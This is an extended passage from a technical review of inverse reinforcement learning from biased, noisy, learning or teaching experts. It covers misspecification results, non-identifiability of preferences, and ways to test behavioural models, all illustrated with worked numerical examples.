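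Suppose y = 1 and x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An optimal expert moves for 90 per cent of these values of x, so its choice gives only 0.47 bits of information on average. A two-step planner moves for 47 per cent of them, so its choice gives almost a full bit. A one-step planner always stays, so its choice gives no information. Which expert's choice is most informative also depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows that x is between 0.8 and 1, the optimal expert's choice gives a full bit and the two-step planner's gives none.

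Chan and colleagues created biased experts by changing one part of the Bellman optimality equation at a time.

| Part changed | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Softened | Random errors |
| Transition probabilities | Raised to a power n and rescaled | Illusion of control if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Weighted towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
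| Reward | Compressed by a logarithm, with losses multiplied by c | Insensitivity to scale, loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replaced by a maximum | Caring only about the peak of an experience |
| Discounting | Lower γ, a short horizon or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

They simulated these experts in 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible levels, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the bias exactly and computed the probability of the true reward from trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps.

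Every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more than optimal behaviour did. With 30 steps, an optimistic expert was the most informative, followed by an expert with n = 0.1, who treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 10. This ranking used the best setting for each bias. Many other settings revealed less than optimal behaviour did, so the ranking doesn't show how informative a typical biased expert is.

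The same paper proves that in some problems optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some biased behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could. In its example, a far-sighted driver who has to merge does so in the same way whatever speed they prefer, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals that preference.

An observer rarely knows the expert's bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found some evidence that knowing its type but not its strength is still better than treating the expert's errors as noise.

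### Separate errors in planning and execution

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) models someone who demonstrates a task to a robot as making two noisy choices. The person chooses a plan, such as which objects to pick up and in what order, and then the movements that carry it out. Each choice has its own inverse temperature, so the model can represent a person who carries out a good plan clumsily or a poor plan well.

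The model evaluates a plan by all the ways of executing it, not only the one with the lowest cost, so it represents a demonstrator's preference for plans that are hard to get wrong. Suppose the first plan succeeds in one attempt in ten, with a cost of 1, and the second always succeeds, with a cost of 2. With both inverse temperatures at 1, the model averages exp(−cost) over the attempts, counting failures as zero, and takes the negative logarithm. This gives 3.3 for the first plan and 2 for the second, so the demonstrator chooses the second 79 per cent of the time.

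The method infers a short program that specifies goals, subgoals and constraints, rather than a table of rewards. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, proposes programs. A planner then scores each program by how reasonable the demonstration would be if the program described the person's intentions. The planner also has to compare the demonstration with plans the person didn't choose, because a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available.

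The researchers tested the method on 35 tasks in a two-dimensional simulation, 25 of them purely spatial. On the spatial tasks, it succeeded in 30 per cent of trials in new scenes after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three, compared with 19 and 22 per cent for the vision-language model without the planner's scores. In experiments with a real robot arm, the method identified the intention in three of four long tasks. After three demonstrations it planned correct behaviour in 57 per cent of new scenes, compared with 10 per cent without the scores.

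These results support the assumption that demonstrators are roughly rational. They don't show whether two kinds of noise are better than one, because the comparison removed the scoring altogether.

### Why behaviour and simplicity aren't enough

All these methods start from a predefined list of biases, and real people may have others. Inferring the reward together with the planner (a behavioural model, sensible or not) would be convenient, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest pair that fits is not enough to identify a person's preferences.

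The first step of the argument is that any reward can explain any policy. Shah and colleagues prove this by choosing, for any reward, a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. In the running example, an expert who stays in A may be an optimal planner with x = 1, a two-step planner with x = 0.5, an expert who always picks the worse action with x = 0, or an expert who would stay whatever the rewards were.

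The second step is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the bad ones. Suppose we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward. The program for the true explanation can compute the observed policy by running the planner on the reward. Adding a few lines turns it into a program for a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the same policy. A few different lines give a reward of 1 for each observed action and a planner that considers only immediate reward. Reversing the sign of the true reward and making the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it also takes very little code.

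These degenerate explanations are therefore never much more complex than the true one. They can be far simpler if the policy is simpler than the reasons behind it, as when an expert weighs many considerations and then always stays. More data doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the whole policy.

The argument doesn't rule out solving the problem with extra assumptions, and Shah and colleagues suggest three. The first is that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out a planner that behaves arbitrarily in each environment, but a planner that minimises the negative of the true reward still fits the expert's behaviour in all of them. The second is that the expert is close to optimal, which excludes the minimising planner. The third is that the observer knows the expert's reward in some tasks, and can therefore learn how the expert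 plans before inferring its reward in others. For example, an experimenter who sets x = 0.5 and y = 1 and sees the expert stay knows that the expert isn't optimal. By varying x until the expert leaves, the experimenter can find the threshold and compare it with those in the table above.

Experiments by Evans and colleagues suggest that people interpret each other's behaviour with the help of prior assumptions. The subjects assumed that people can be tempted and can know this about themselves, and the walkers' paths alone didn't establish either assumption. The fact that people interpret each other's behaviour all the time therefore doesn't necessarily refute the argument.

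### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions with simulated demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares had rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would lead. Each demonstrator also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The learner represented the demonstrator's planner with a neural network that imitates value iteration, and inferred rewards by adjusting them until the network's output matched the demonstrations.

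One version learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a learner obtained by planning optimally for the inferred reward, averaged over the six demonstrators in each group.

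| Assumed planner | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, imitated by the network | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational, imitated by the network | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned from an optimal starting point | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned without a starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Optimal, computed almost exactly | 96% | 48% | 72% |

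Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. However, for every demonstrator without noise, including the five biased ones, the best results came from assuming optimality and computing the plan almost exactly. The network's inaccuracy hurt the results more than the wrong assumption about bias did. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until such networks improve, learners need a middle ground between using flexible methods and relying on known facts about human biases.

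In this test, noise undermined the optimality assumption much more than bias did. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an observer who assumes optimality can identify the best square if the demonstrator eventually reaches it, and a learner can then do well by going there and staying. This explanation does not apply to the running example, where the biased experts never reach B. The test therefore supports assuming optimality for experts whose biases change their route but not their destination.

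The version without a starting point shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids better than the version that started from an optimal planner (72 against 64 per cent), but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. A learner can therefore predict actions well, even in new environments, without having separated the reward from the planner correctly.

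### Bounding the loss without explaining it

A modeller may not know why an expert falls short but still have some idea by how much. Suppose the expert stays in A for ever and loses at most ε compared with the best policy. The best alternative is to move at once, so the reward must satisfy

9y − 10x ≤ ε.

With y = 1 and ε = 4, x must be at least 0.5. The true reward meets this condition, whether the expert stayed because of a short horizon, a present bias or a false belief. With ε = 0, the condition is x ≥ 0.9, the same as for an optimal expert. With ε = 9, x can be any value from zero upwards.

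Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use such bounds to add information to the demonstrations of an optimal expert. They imagine a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and young talents. In the example, an optimal expert who moves shows that x ≤ 0.9y. Adding a second expert who always stays and loses at most 5 shows that x ≥ 0.4 when y = 1.

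The second expert limits the losses ζ of the actions that the optimal expert doesn't take, because the expected discounted sum of ζ over the second expert's actions can't exceed the bound from any starting state. The second expert is useful only if it sometimes acts differently from the optimal one and the bound is fairly tight. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating this smaller set of rewards from samples is harder than estimating the feasible set for a single expert.

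Kim and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal. For each demonstrator k, they relax the earlier optimality condition to allow a duality gap of up to εₖ instead of zero. The rewards that satisfy the conditions for every demonstrator form the joint feasible set.

Two imperfect experts can be quite informative together. Let y = 1, and suppose the first expert always stays and loses at most 4, so x ≥ 0.5. The second stays for one step, then moves, and loses at most 0.5. If x were above 0.9, the best policy would be to stay for ever, and the second expert would lose 9x − 8.1. Since this loss is at most 0.5, x is at most about 0.96. Together the two experts narrow x to between 0.5 and 0.96, whereas an optimal expert alone would show only that x ≤ 0.9.

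Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the newcomer's bound is small enough. It is enough for the bound to be below the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators never visited, divided by the number of pairs they did visit. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of its time on other pairs, a bound below 0.004 is enough. This threshold is small because the rewards must add up to 1 over all pairs.

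Two further theorems limit the truly optimal policy's loss under any reward left in the set. In the first, the limit is small if some mixture of the demonstrators has an occupancy measure close to the optimal one and small loss bounds εₖ. The second doesn't need any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Suppose that under a wrong reward, the truly optimal policy loses more than δ and demonstrator k does worse than that policy by more than εₖ − δ. Then demonstrator k's total loss exceeds εₖ, so its constraint excludes the reward. A sufficiently varied group of demonstrators can exclude every reward under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ.

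The experiments tested both cases on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, averaging over 20 random maps. In one case, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. With Kim and colleagues' method, the truly optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all 20, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 with a maximum entropy method. In the other case, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others', so none was close to optimal. The loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with Kim and colleagues' method but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum entropy method, which assigns high reward to whatever most demonstrators did. The maximum entropy method used a fixed inverse temperature of 1, so these figures may understate how well a tuned noisy model can perform.

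They also trained a small language model on demonstrations from five simulated users of arithmetic tools. Each user could call only one tool correctly. The model ranked the correct response above one with at most one mistake in 70 per cent of comparisons on average, against 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method.

The theorems assume that the bounds are large enough for the set to include the rewards the modeller is looking for. If the first expert's bound were 3 instead of 4, the set would exclude the true reward, x = 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. The modeller can't infer the bounds from behaviour alone, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave: an expert who stays in A loses nothing if x = 1 and a great deal if x = 0.

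### Experts who are still learning

So far the expert has had a fixed way of choosing, but an expert may still be learning. A person who is new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing the person's rewards.

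They first model the expert as a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward the learner has lost so far by not following the best policy, and a no-regret learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as the learner by assuming the learner's latest action in each state is the best one. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's regret by at most the number of states.

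The observer is not guaranteed to learn anything beyond the best action. A learner that takes the first action at every step has no regret if only that action is rewarded, and none if all actions are rewarded equally, so no method can tell these cases apart. The same limit applies to a deterministic optimal expert.

Their second model is a learner who applies the softmax rule to increasingly accurate estimates of the action values. As in the earlier softmax models, we can infer the action gaps from how often the learner chooses each action, but early mistakes distort these frequencies. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers half the time for 20 evenings and 90 per cent of the time after that. Over 100 evenings, the expected share of thrillers is 82 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.5 instead of the correct 2.2. Over 1,000 evenings, the share is 89 per cent and the log-odds are 2.1.

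Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general guarantee for this simple averaging. If the learner's total estimation error grows like the square root of time, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error per step therefore shrinks to zero. The guarantee holds only if β is known and the learner keeps choosing every action with a probability that isn't too small. A person who stops trying comedies altogether is closer to the first model, and the observer will not learn how much that person dislikes comedies.

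### Experts who act in order to teach

An expert who knows someone is watching may give up some reward to be understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human, who knows the reward, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth w to the human and a staple is worth 1 − w, where w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

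A human who ignores the robot does best by making two staples when w is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. At w = 0.49, this human makes two staples, and the robot concludes that w is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The human would lose only 0.02 by making one of each, and could lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. The best arrangement is for the human to make one of each whenever w is between 0.446 and 0.554.

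The robot has to account for the fact that the human is teaching. If it assumed that the human was simply maximising the value of the two items, it would infer exact indifference (w = 0.5) from one of each. That conclusion does little harm here, but the robot would also infer from two staples only that w is at most 0.5, whereas a teaching human makes two staples only when w is below 0.446.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the best pair of policies for the expert and the robot doesn't have the expert act as if no robot were watching. Finding that pair is difficult, but the problem reduces to planning for a single agent who can't see the reward. The robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about the reward, not the whole history.

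Teaching can help even when the robot wrongly assumes that the expert is simply doing the task. In a navigation task with two areas of high reward, a robot that watched an optimal trajectory learned where the highest reward was and little else. The researchers then computed the best trajectory for a human to show a robot that runs standard IRL. This trajectory passed through both areas and improved the robot's estimate of the reward. They conclude that designers should expect people to depart from optimal behaviour when they demonstrate a task to a machine. Recordings of people at work and demonstrations made for the learner therefore need different behavioural models.

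## What a wrong expert model does to the inferred reward, and how to test for it

An observer who assumes the wrong behavioural model often sees no sign of the error. For example, the two-step planner who stays in A behaves exactly like an optimal expert with a higher x. The observer therefore needs to know which mistakes about the expert make the inferred reward wrong, and how to detect them.

### Which mistakes are harmless

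Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the expert's policy as g(R*), where R* is its true reward and g is its actual behavioural model. The observer assumes a model f, and so settles on some reward R′ that satisfies

f(R′) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to the mistake if every such R′ is equivalent to R*. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. For example, if a driver can take three roads worth 3, 2 and 1, a reward that makes them worth 3, 1 and 2 has the same optimal policy but a different ranking, which matters if the best road is closed. Robustness also requires that f gives an equivalent reward when the expert does follow f, and that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f.

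| Assumed model | The inferred optimal policies are right if the expert | The inferred ranking is right if the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | takes all the optimal actions and no others | (no guarantee) |
| Boltzmann-rational | gives every action some probability, and the best actions the highest | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | follows the entropy model, with any λ |

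These results come from a single lemma. Inference with a wrong expert model recovers a reward equivalent to the expert's true reward only if the expert always acts as the model would predict for some equivalent reward.

Replacing a reward with another that has the same optimal policies does not change the behaviour the optimality model predicts. No expert who behaves differently can therefore meet the lemma's condition. Whenever the expert's actions differ from the optimal ones, the observer infers a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

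This applies to an expert who shows every optimal action. An expert who picks one action per state leaves the reward ambiguous even when the observer's model is right. After seeing the expert move, the observer can't tell whether moving is the only optimal action (x < 0.9y) or staying is just as good (x = 0.9y). This ambiguity does little harm if the learner copies the observed action wherever the inferred reward leaves a tie.

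The guarantees have to hold for every possible reward, so a single failure breaks them. Suppose y = 1, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the observer mistakes a two-step planner for an optimal expert. The two experts behave differently only when x is between 0.47 and 0.9, which happens 43 per cent of the time, and the observer then infers the wrong optimal policy.

The Boltzmann-rational model gives the right optimal policies for a much larger class of experts. Apart from giving every action some probability, the expert only has to satisfy

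argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a),

which means that its likeliest actions are the best ones. The condition is sufficient because the observer infers the order of the action values from the order of the probabilities. Suppose x = 0.1 and y = 1, and the expert slips on a tenth of visits whatever the stakes. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 5 infers x = 0.46. That is far off, but it still makes moving the best action. On a ten-step road to B, however, the observer would predict that the expert stays, and the expert would leave.

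A deterministic expert gives some actions zero probability, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such actions as very unlikely instead of impossible. Wrongly assuming that the expert is noisy would then leave the optimal policy unchanged, though it exaggerates the differences in value between actions.

A wrong β is the only mistake the observer can make and still rank all the policies correctly. It multiplies every inferred action gap by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the policies. In the earlier example, an observer who assumed β = 10 instead of 5 inferred x = 0.7 instead of 0.5. That reward is the true one halved and then shaped to make y equal 1 again, so it is safe in the original environment but not on a longer road.

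The entropy model is robust to a wrong λ for the same reason. It is less reliable than the Boltzmann-rational model for inferring optimal policies, because its most likely action need not be the best. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 5, x = 0.928 and y = 1 stays on 80 per cent of visits. An observer who assumes the entropy model with λ = 0.2 infers x = 0.888 and wrongly concludes that moving is better. Under the entropy model, an expert indifferent between staying and moving would move only 16.5 per cent of the time, so the observer interprets a rate of 20 per cent as a preference for moving.

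### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose x = 0.6, y = 1 and γ = 0.9. The expert moves, because 0.6 is less than 0.9. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 underestimates the expert's patience and attributes the move to a low reward for A. The observer therefore infers that x is at most 0.5y, which rules out the true reward.

Copying the expert is still safe, because every reward with x ≤ 0.5y also makes moving optimal at γ = 0.9. But these rewards give wrong predictions about longer roads. Even the permitted value closest to the truth, x = 0.5, implies at the correct discount factor that the expert would take a road of up to six steps, when its real limit is four.

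If the observer instead assumes γ = 0.9 when the expert's true discount factor is 0.5, the observer infers x ≤ 0.9y from a move. This range contains the true reward, but it also contains rewards under which the expert would have stayed, such as x = 0.8 and y = 1.

Even a small error in γ can matter, because potential shaping moves reward between time steps, and these changes cancel out at only one discount factor. Suppose staying pays 0.5, moving costs 45 and B pays 6 at every step. At γ = 0.9, moving is worth −45 + 54 = 9 and staying 5, as in the original example. At γ = 0.89, moving is worth about 3.5 and staying about 4.5. If the expert uses 0.9 and moves, an observer who assumes 0.89 therefore rejects the true reward. With a larger investment, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

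Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every behavioural model whose predictions don't change under shaping, whenever the expert's actions affect the transitions. They find the result surprising, since modellers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. A modeller can also assume a discount factor without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming the expert is short-sighted.

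### Wrong transition probabilities

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem if the reward can depend on where the expert ends up. Suppose an attempt to leave A succeeds half the time, and the expert gains an extra 100 when it succeeds and loses 100 when it fails. These amounts cancel on average, so they don't affect the expert's behaviour. An observer who believes that 51 per cent of attempts succeed would calculate that they add 2 to the average value of each attempt.

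Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the example of a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so behaviour on this grid can't distinguish the two rewards. Without slipping, the first reward encourages the agent to go right and the second discourages it.

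Restricting the reward can make a wrong discount factor γ harmless. If the reward in the running example depends only on the state, an observed move implies y ≥ x for any γ above zero. Skalse and Abate mention that the discount factor also stops mattering when the reward is for just one transition. However, the restriction has to be true of the expert, or it introduces a new mistake.

### How large the error can be

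The 2023 results cover only whether two rewards are exactly equivalent, and they assume unlimited data. At the time, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct policies. In their 2024 paper, they measure the distance between rewards and find no such guarantee.

Skalse and Abate compute this distance, called STARC, by first replacing each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and shifts between possible outcomes. They then scale the two results to length 1 and take half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the order is reversed. By this formula, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

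With this measure, they prove that a model unaffected by reward shaping can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if γ is wrong, however small the error. The same is true if the transition probabilities are wrong and the model is unaffected by shifts of reward between outcomes. The optimality model can't guarantee small distances even when it is correct, because rewards with the same optimal policy can rank the other policies very differently.

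Even if the expert's policy is always close to the one the model predicts, no model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards. In the running example with y = 1 and β = 5, a Boltzmann-rational expert moves 51.2 per cent of the time if x = 0.89 and 48.8 per cent if x = 0.901, so a small change in the observed frequency can reverse the inferred ranking.

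The distance between these two rewards is 1, but a learner that confuses them loses at most 0.1 out of a total of about 9. STARC distances limit the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, which is tiny here. The results for the discount factor and transitions are more worrying, because the losses and gains that cancel can be large. In the investment example, a learner that knew the true reward but planned with γ = 0.89 would stay and lose 4.

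These are worst cases, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that in Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrong models could lead to large errors, but the errors shrank as the assumed model approached the true one.

Villin and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for a narrower class of mistakes. They assume that the expert follows the entropy model for a reward close to its true one, and that this reward explains its behaviour in every environment the learner observes. For instance, the expert might be slightly mistaken about the goal, or noisier than the learner assumes. One part of the learner's loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the rest is proportional to the expert's own loss and doesn't shrink with more data. If the only mistake is in the assumed noise level, the bound on the expert's loss grows with the square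 of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for a 50 per cent error as for a 10 per cent error.

This result does not cover deterministic experts, because it relies on noise to identify the reward. Treating them as experts with very little noise makes the constants in the bounds grow. The result may also not cover an expert with a different discount factor, because explaining that expert's choices can require a different reward in each environment.

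### What one environment can test

A modeller who sees a deterministic policy in a single environment can test whether it is optimal only by restricting which rewards are allowed. Even then, the modeller needs to check how many policies would fail the test.

For the commuter between A and B, whose reward depends only on the state, two of the four deterministic policies (always crossing and never crossing) are optimal only if both states have equal rewards. If the modeller rules out equal rewards, an expert who picked an action for each state at random would still fit the optimality model half the time, so a good fit is weak evidence of optimality in this case.

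The test is much stronger if the experimenter sets x and y, as in the earlier test for biases. But the experimenter has to be sure that the expert cares about nothing else, such as the effort of moving.

### Three choices that no reward explains

Several environments together can refute optimality with much weaker restrictions. Suppose an attempt to leave A succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the expert there. An expert who keeps trying earns W, where

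W = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10y + 0.5W),

so W is about 8.18y. If the expert tries to leave, x is at most 0.818y. Now suppose the same expert stays when the move always succeeds, which implies x ≥ 0.9y. No reward with y > 0 satisfies both conditions.

Negative rewards, such as x = −0.85 and y = −1, would explain this behaviour. An expert with these rewards dislikes both states, and attempting a move that may fail lets the expert avoid the negative reward for choosing to stay without being certain to end up in B. The modeller can test this explanation by closing the road, so that every attempt fails. An expert who dislikes staying would keep trying, because trying carries no penalty.

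If the expert stays when the road is closed, only constant rewards fit the three choices, even if trying to leave has its own reward z.

| Success rate of the move | Choice | Implied condition if z = 0 | Implied condition for any z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | tries to leave | x ≤ 0.818y | x ≤ 0.182z + 0.818y |
| Always | stays | x ≥ 0.9y | x ≥ 0.1z + 0.9y |
| Never | stays | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ z |

Together, the conditions for half and always require z to be at least y, so x can't exceed z. With the closed road, x must equal z, and then y must equal both. The same argument works for any discount factor between 0 and 1, so a wrong γ can't explain the contradiction. The expert may enjoy taking chances, have misunderstood the success rates, or have chosen an action by mistake.

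Slips are a serious concern with so few choices. If the expert slips on a tenth of visits, the chance of at least one slip in three choices is 27 per cent. Observing each choice three times and taking the majority reduces the chance of misreading at least one of them to 8 per cent.

Observing an expert can be informative even when it can't reach any goal. When Villin and colleagues used their method to choose from 100 random mazes, it often selected ones in which every goal was out of the expert's reach. If the rest of such a maze was open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward.

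### Changing the reward by a known amount

The experimenter can also leave the transitions unchanged and add a known reward to the expert's own. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) studies a person whose private reward stays the same across many tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. For instance, a driver may care about courtesy whether parking or commuting.

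If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the private reward by binary search. In each state, the expert either stays or goes to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The learner adds a known reward to staying and observes which the expert chooses. Each demonstration halves the possible range for every state at once. If the private rewards are between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate them all to within 0.01, however many states there are. This speed depends on the expert being optimal and deterministic, because a single mistake makes the learner discard the half of the range that contains the true reward.

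The same method can recover x, y and γ in the running example. Suppose the experimenter gives the expert a bonus c each time it stays, and varies the number of steps n on the road to B. The expert leaves when x + c is below γⁿy, so it switches to staying when the bonus reaches γⁿy − x.

| Steps to B | Bonus at which the expert starts to stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.156 |

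The bonus falls by 0.09 from one step to two, and by 0.081 from two to three. The ratio of these drops is γ = 0.9. The first drop equals γ(1 − γ)y, which gives y = 1, and then x = 0.5. If moving has no reward, the three shorter roads determine the reward, its scale and the discount factor. The four-step road can then test the model, which predicts a bonus of 0.156.

Some biased experts would pass this test. The naive expert who halves all future reward leaves when x + c is below 0.5 × γⁿy, just as an optimal expert would if B were worth half as much to them. The experimenter would recover x and γ correctly, infer y = 0.5, and still predict the fourth road correctly. To detect the bias, the experimenter would need to know y from another source.

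When the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues let it act for the person and receive a demonstration only after losing more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) containing the rewards that are still possible, and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction rules out half the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the rest in a smaller one. The learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards. For 20 states and ε = 0.1 that is about 3,900, so the bound is too loose to detect many suboptimal experts. A more useful test is to check after each correction whether any reward still satisfies all the constraints.

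### Predicting new choices

Predicting the expert's choices on new visits to a familiar state is a weak test, since a copied policy would do equally well. Even new environments may not help if the rival models make the same predictions there. Suppose the expert with x = 0.6, y = 1 and γ = 0.9 faces roads of one to five steps. It leaves when the road has four steps or fewer and stays when it has five. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers that x is between 0.59y and 0.66y, while one who assumes γ = 0.5 infers that it is between 0.03y and 0.06y. Both observers can explain all five choices.

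If both observers know that y = 1, adding a bonus of 0.4 for staying on the one-step road makes their predictions differ. With γ = 0.9, staying is now worth at least 0.99, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the expert should stay. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth at most 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the expert should leave. Before collecting more data, a modeller should look for a choice like this, where the fitted models predict different actions.

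### Comparing likelihoods

For noisy experts, modellers can compare the probability each model assigns to the observed actions. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, the standard way to fit a softmax model is to choose the reward that maximises the log-likelihood of those actions. A strictly optimal model assigns zero probability to any suboptimal action, so a fair comparison has to give that model a slip rate, meaning some probability that the expert acts suboptimally.

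In one state, an optimal expert who slips on a tenth of visits and a Boltzmann-rational expert with the right action gap have the same likelihood. The models make different predictions when the action gap changes. Suppose the expert moves on 88 of 100 visits, and on 73 of another 100 visits when staying pays a bonus of 0.2. The best-fitting single slip rate is 19.5 per cent. A Boltzmann-rational model with x = 0.5, y = 1 and β = 5 fits both frequencies, and makes the data about 40 times as probable as the single slip rate does.

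The Boltzmann-rational model owes part of this advantage to being able to adjust both x and β to match the two frequencies. A bonus of 0.3 gives a fairer test. The fitted Boltzmann-rational model predicts that the expert will move 62 per cent of the time, while the slip model still predicts about 80 per cent. With 100 visits, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, so the result should clearly favour one model.

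A higher likelihood is evidence for a behavioural model, but the reward inferred with it may still be wrong, because rewards that differ only by shaping give the same action probabilities, and so the same likelihood, in any one environment.

### Results in new environments and with people

Villin and colleagues measured how well inferred rewards transfer, using simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner saw 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. When the training environments were uniformly diverse, IRL from a single environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18, compared with 0.15 for behavioural cloning. Cycling through ten environments reduced IRL's loss to 0.03. The reward inferred from one environment therefore transferred no better than a copied policy, even though the experts followed the assumed model exactly.

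Simulations like these can't show how well the models describe people. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which found observable differences between human data and data generated under the standard assumptions. These differences show that the models are wrong, but not how much the models' errors distort the inferred reward. The better route recommendations in the Google Maps study are good evidence that its inferred reward is useful for choosing routes, but they don't establish that travellers plan optimally.

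People may fail a test of optimality because the records are incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note that a sensible treatment can look like a mistake if the doctor saw something that the data leave out. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If that change is small and concerns something the doctor could plausibly have noticed, missing information is a reasonable explanation.
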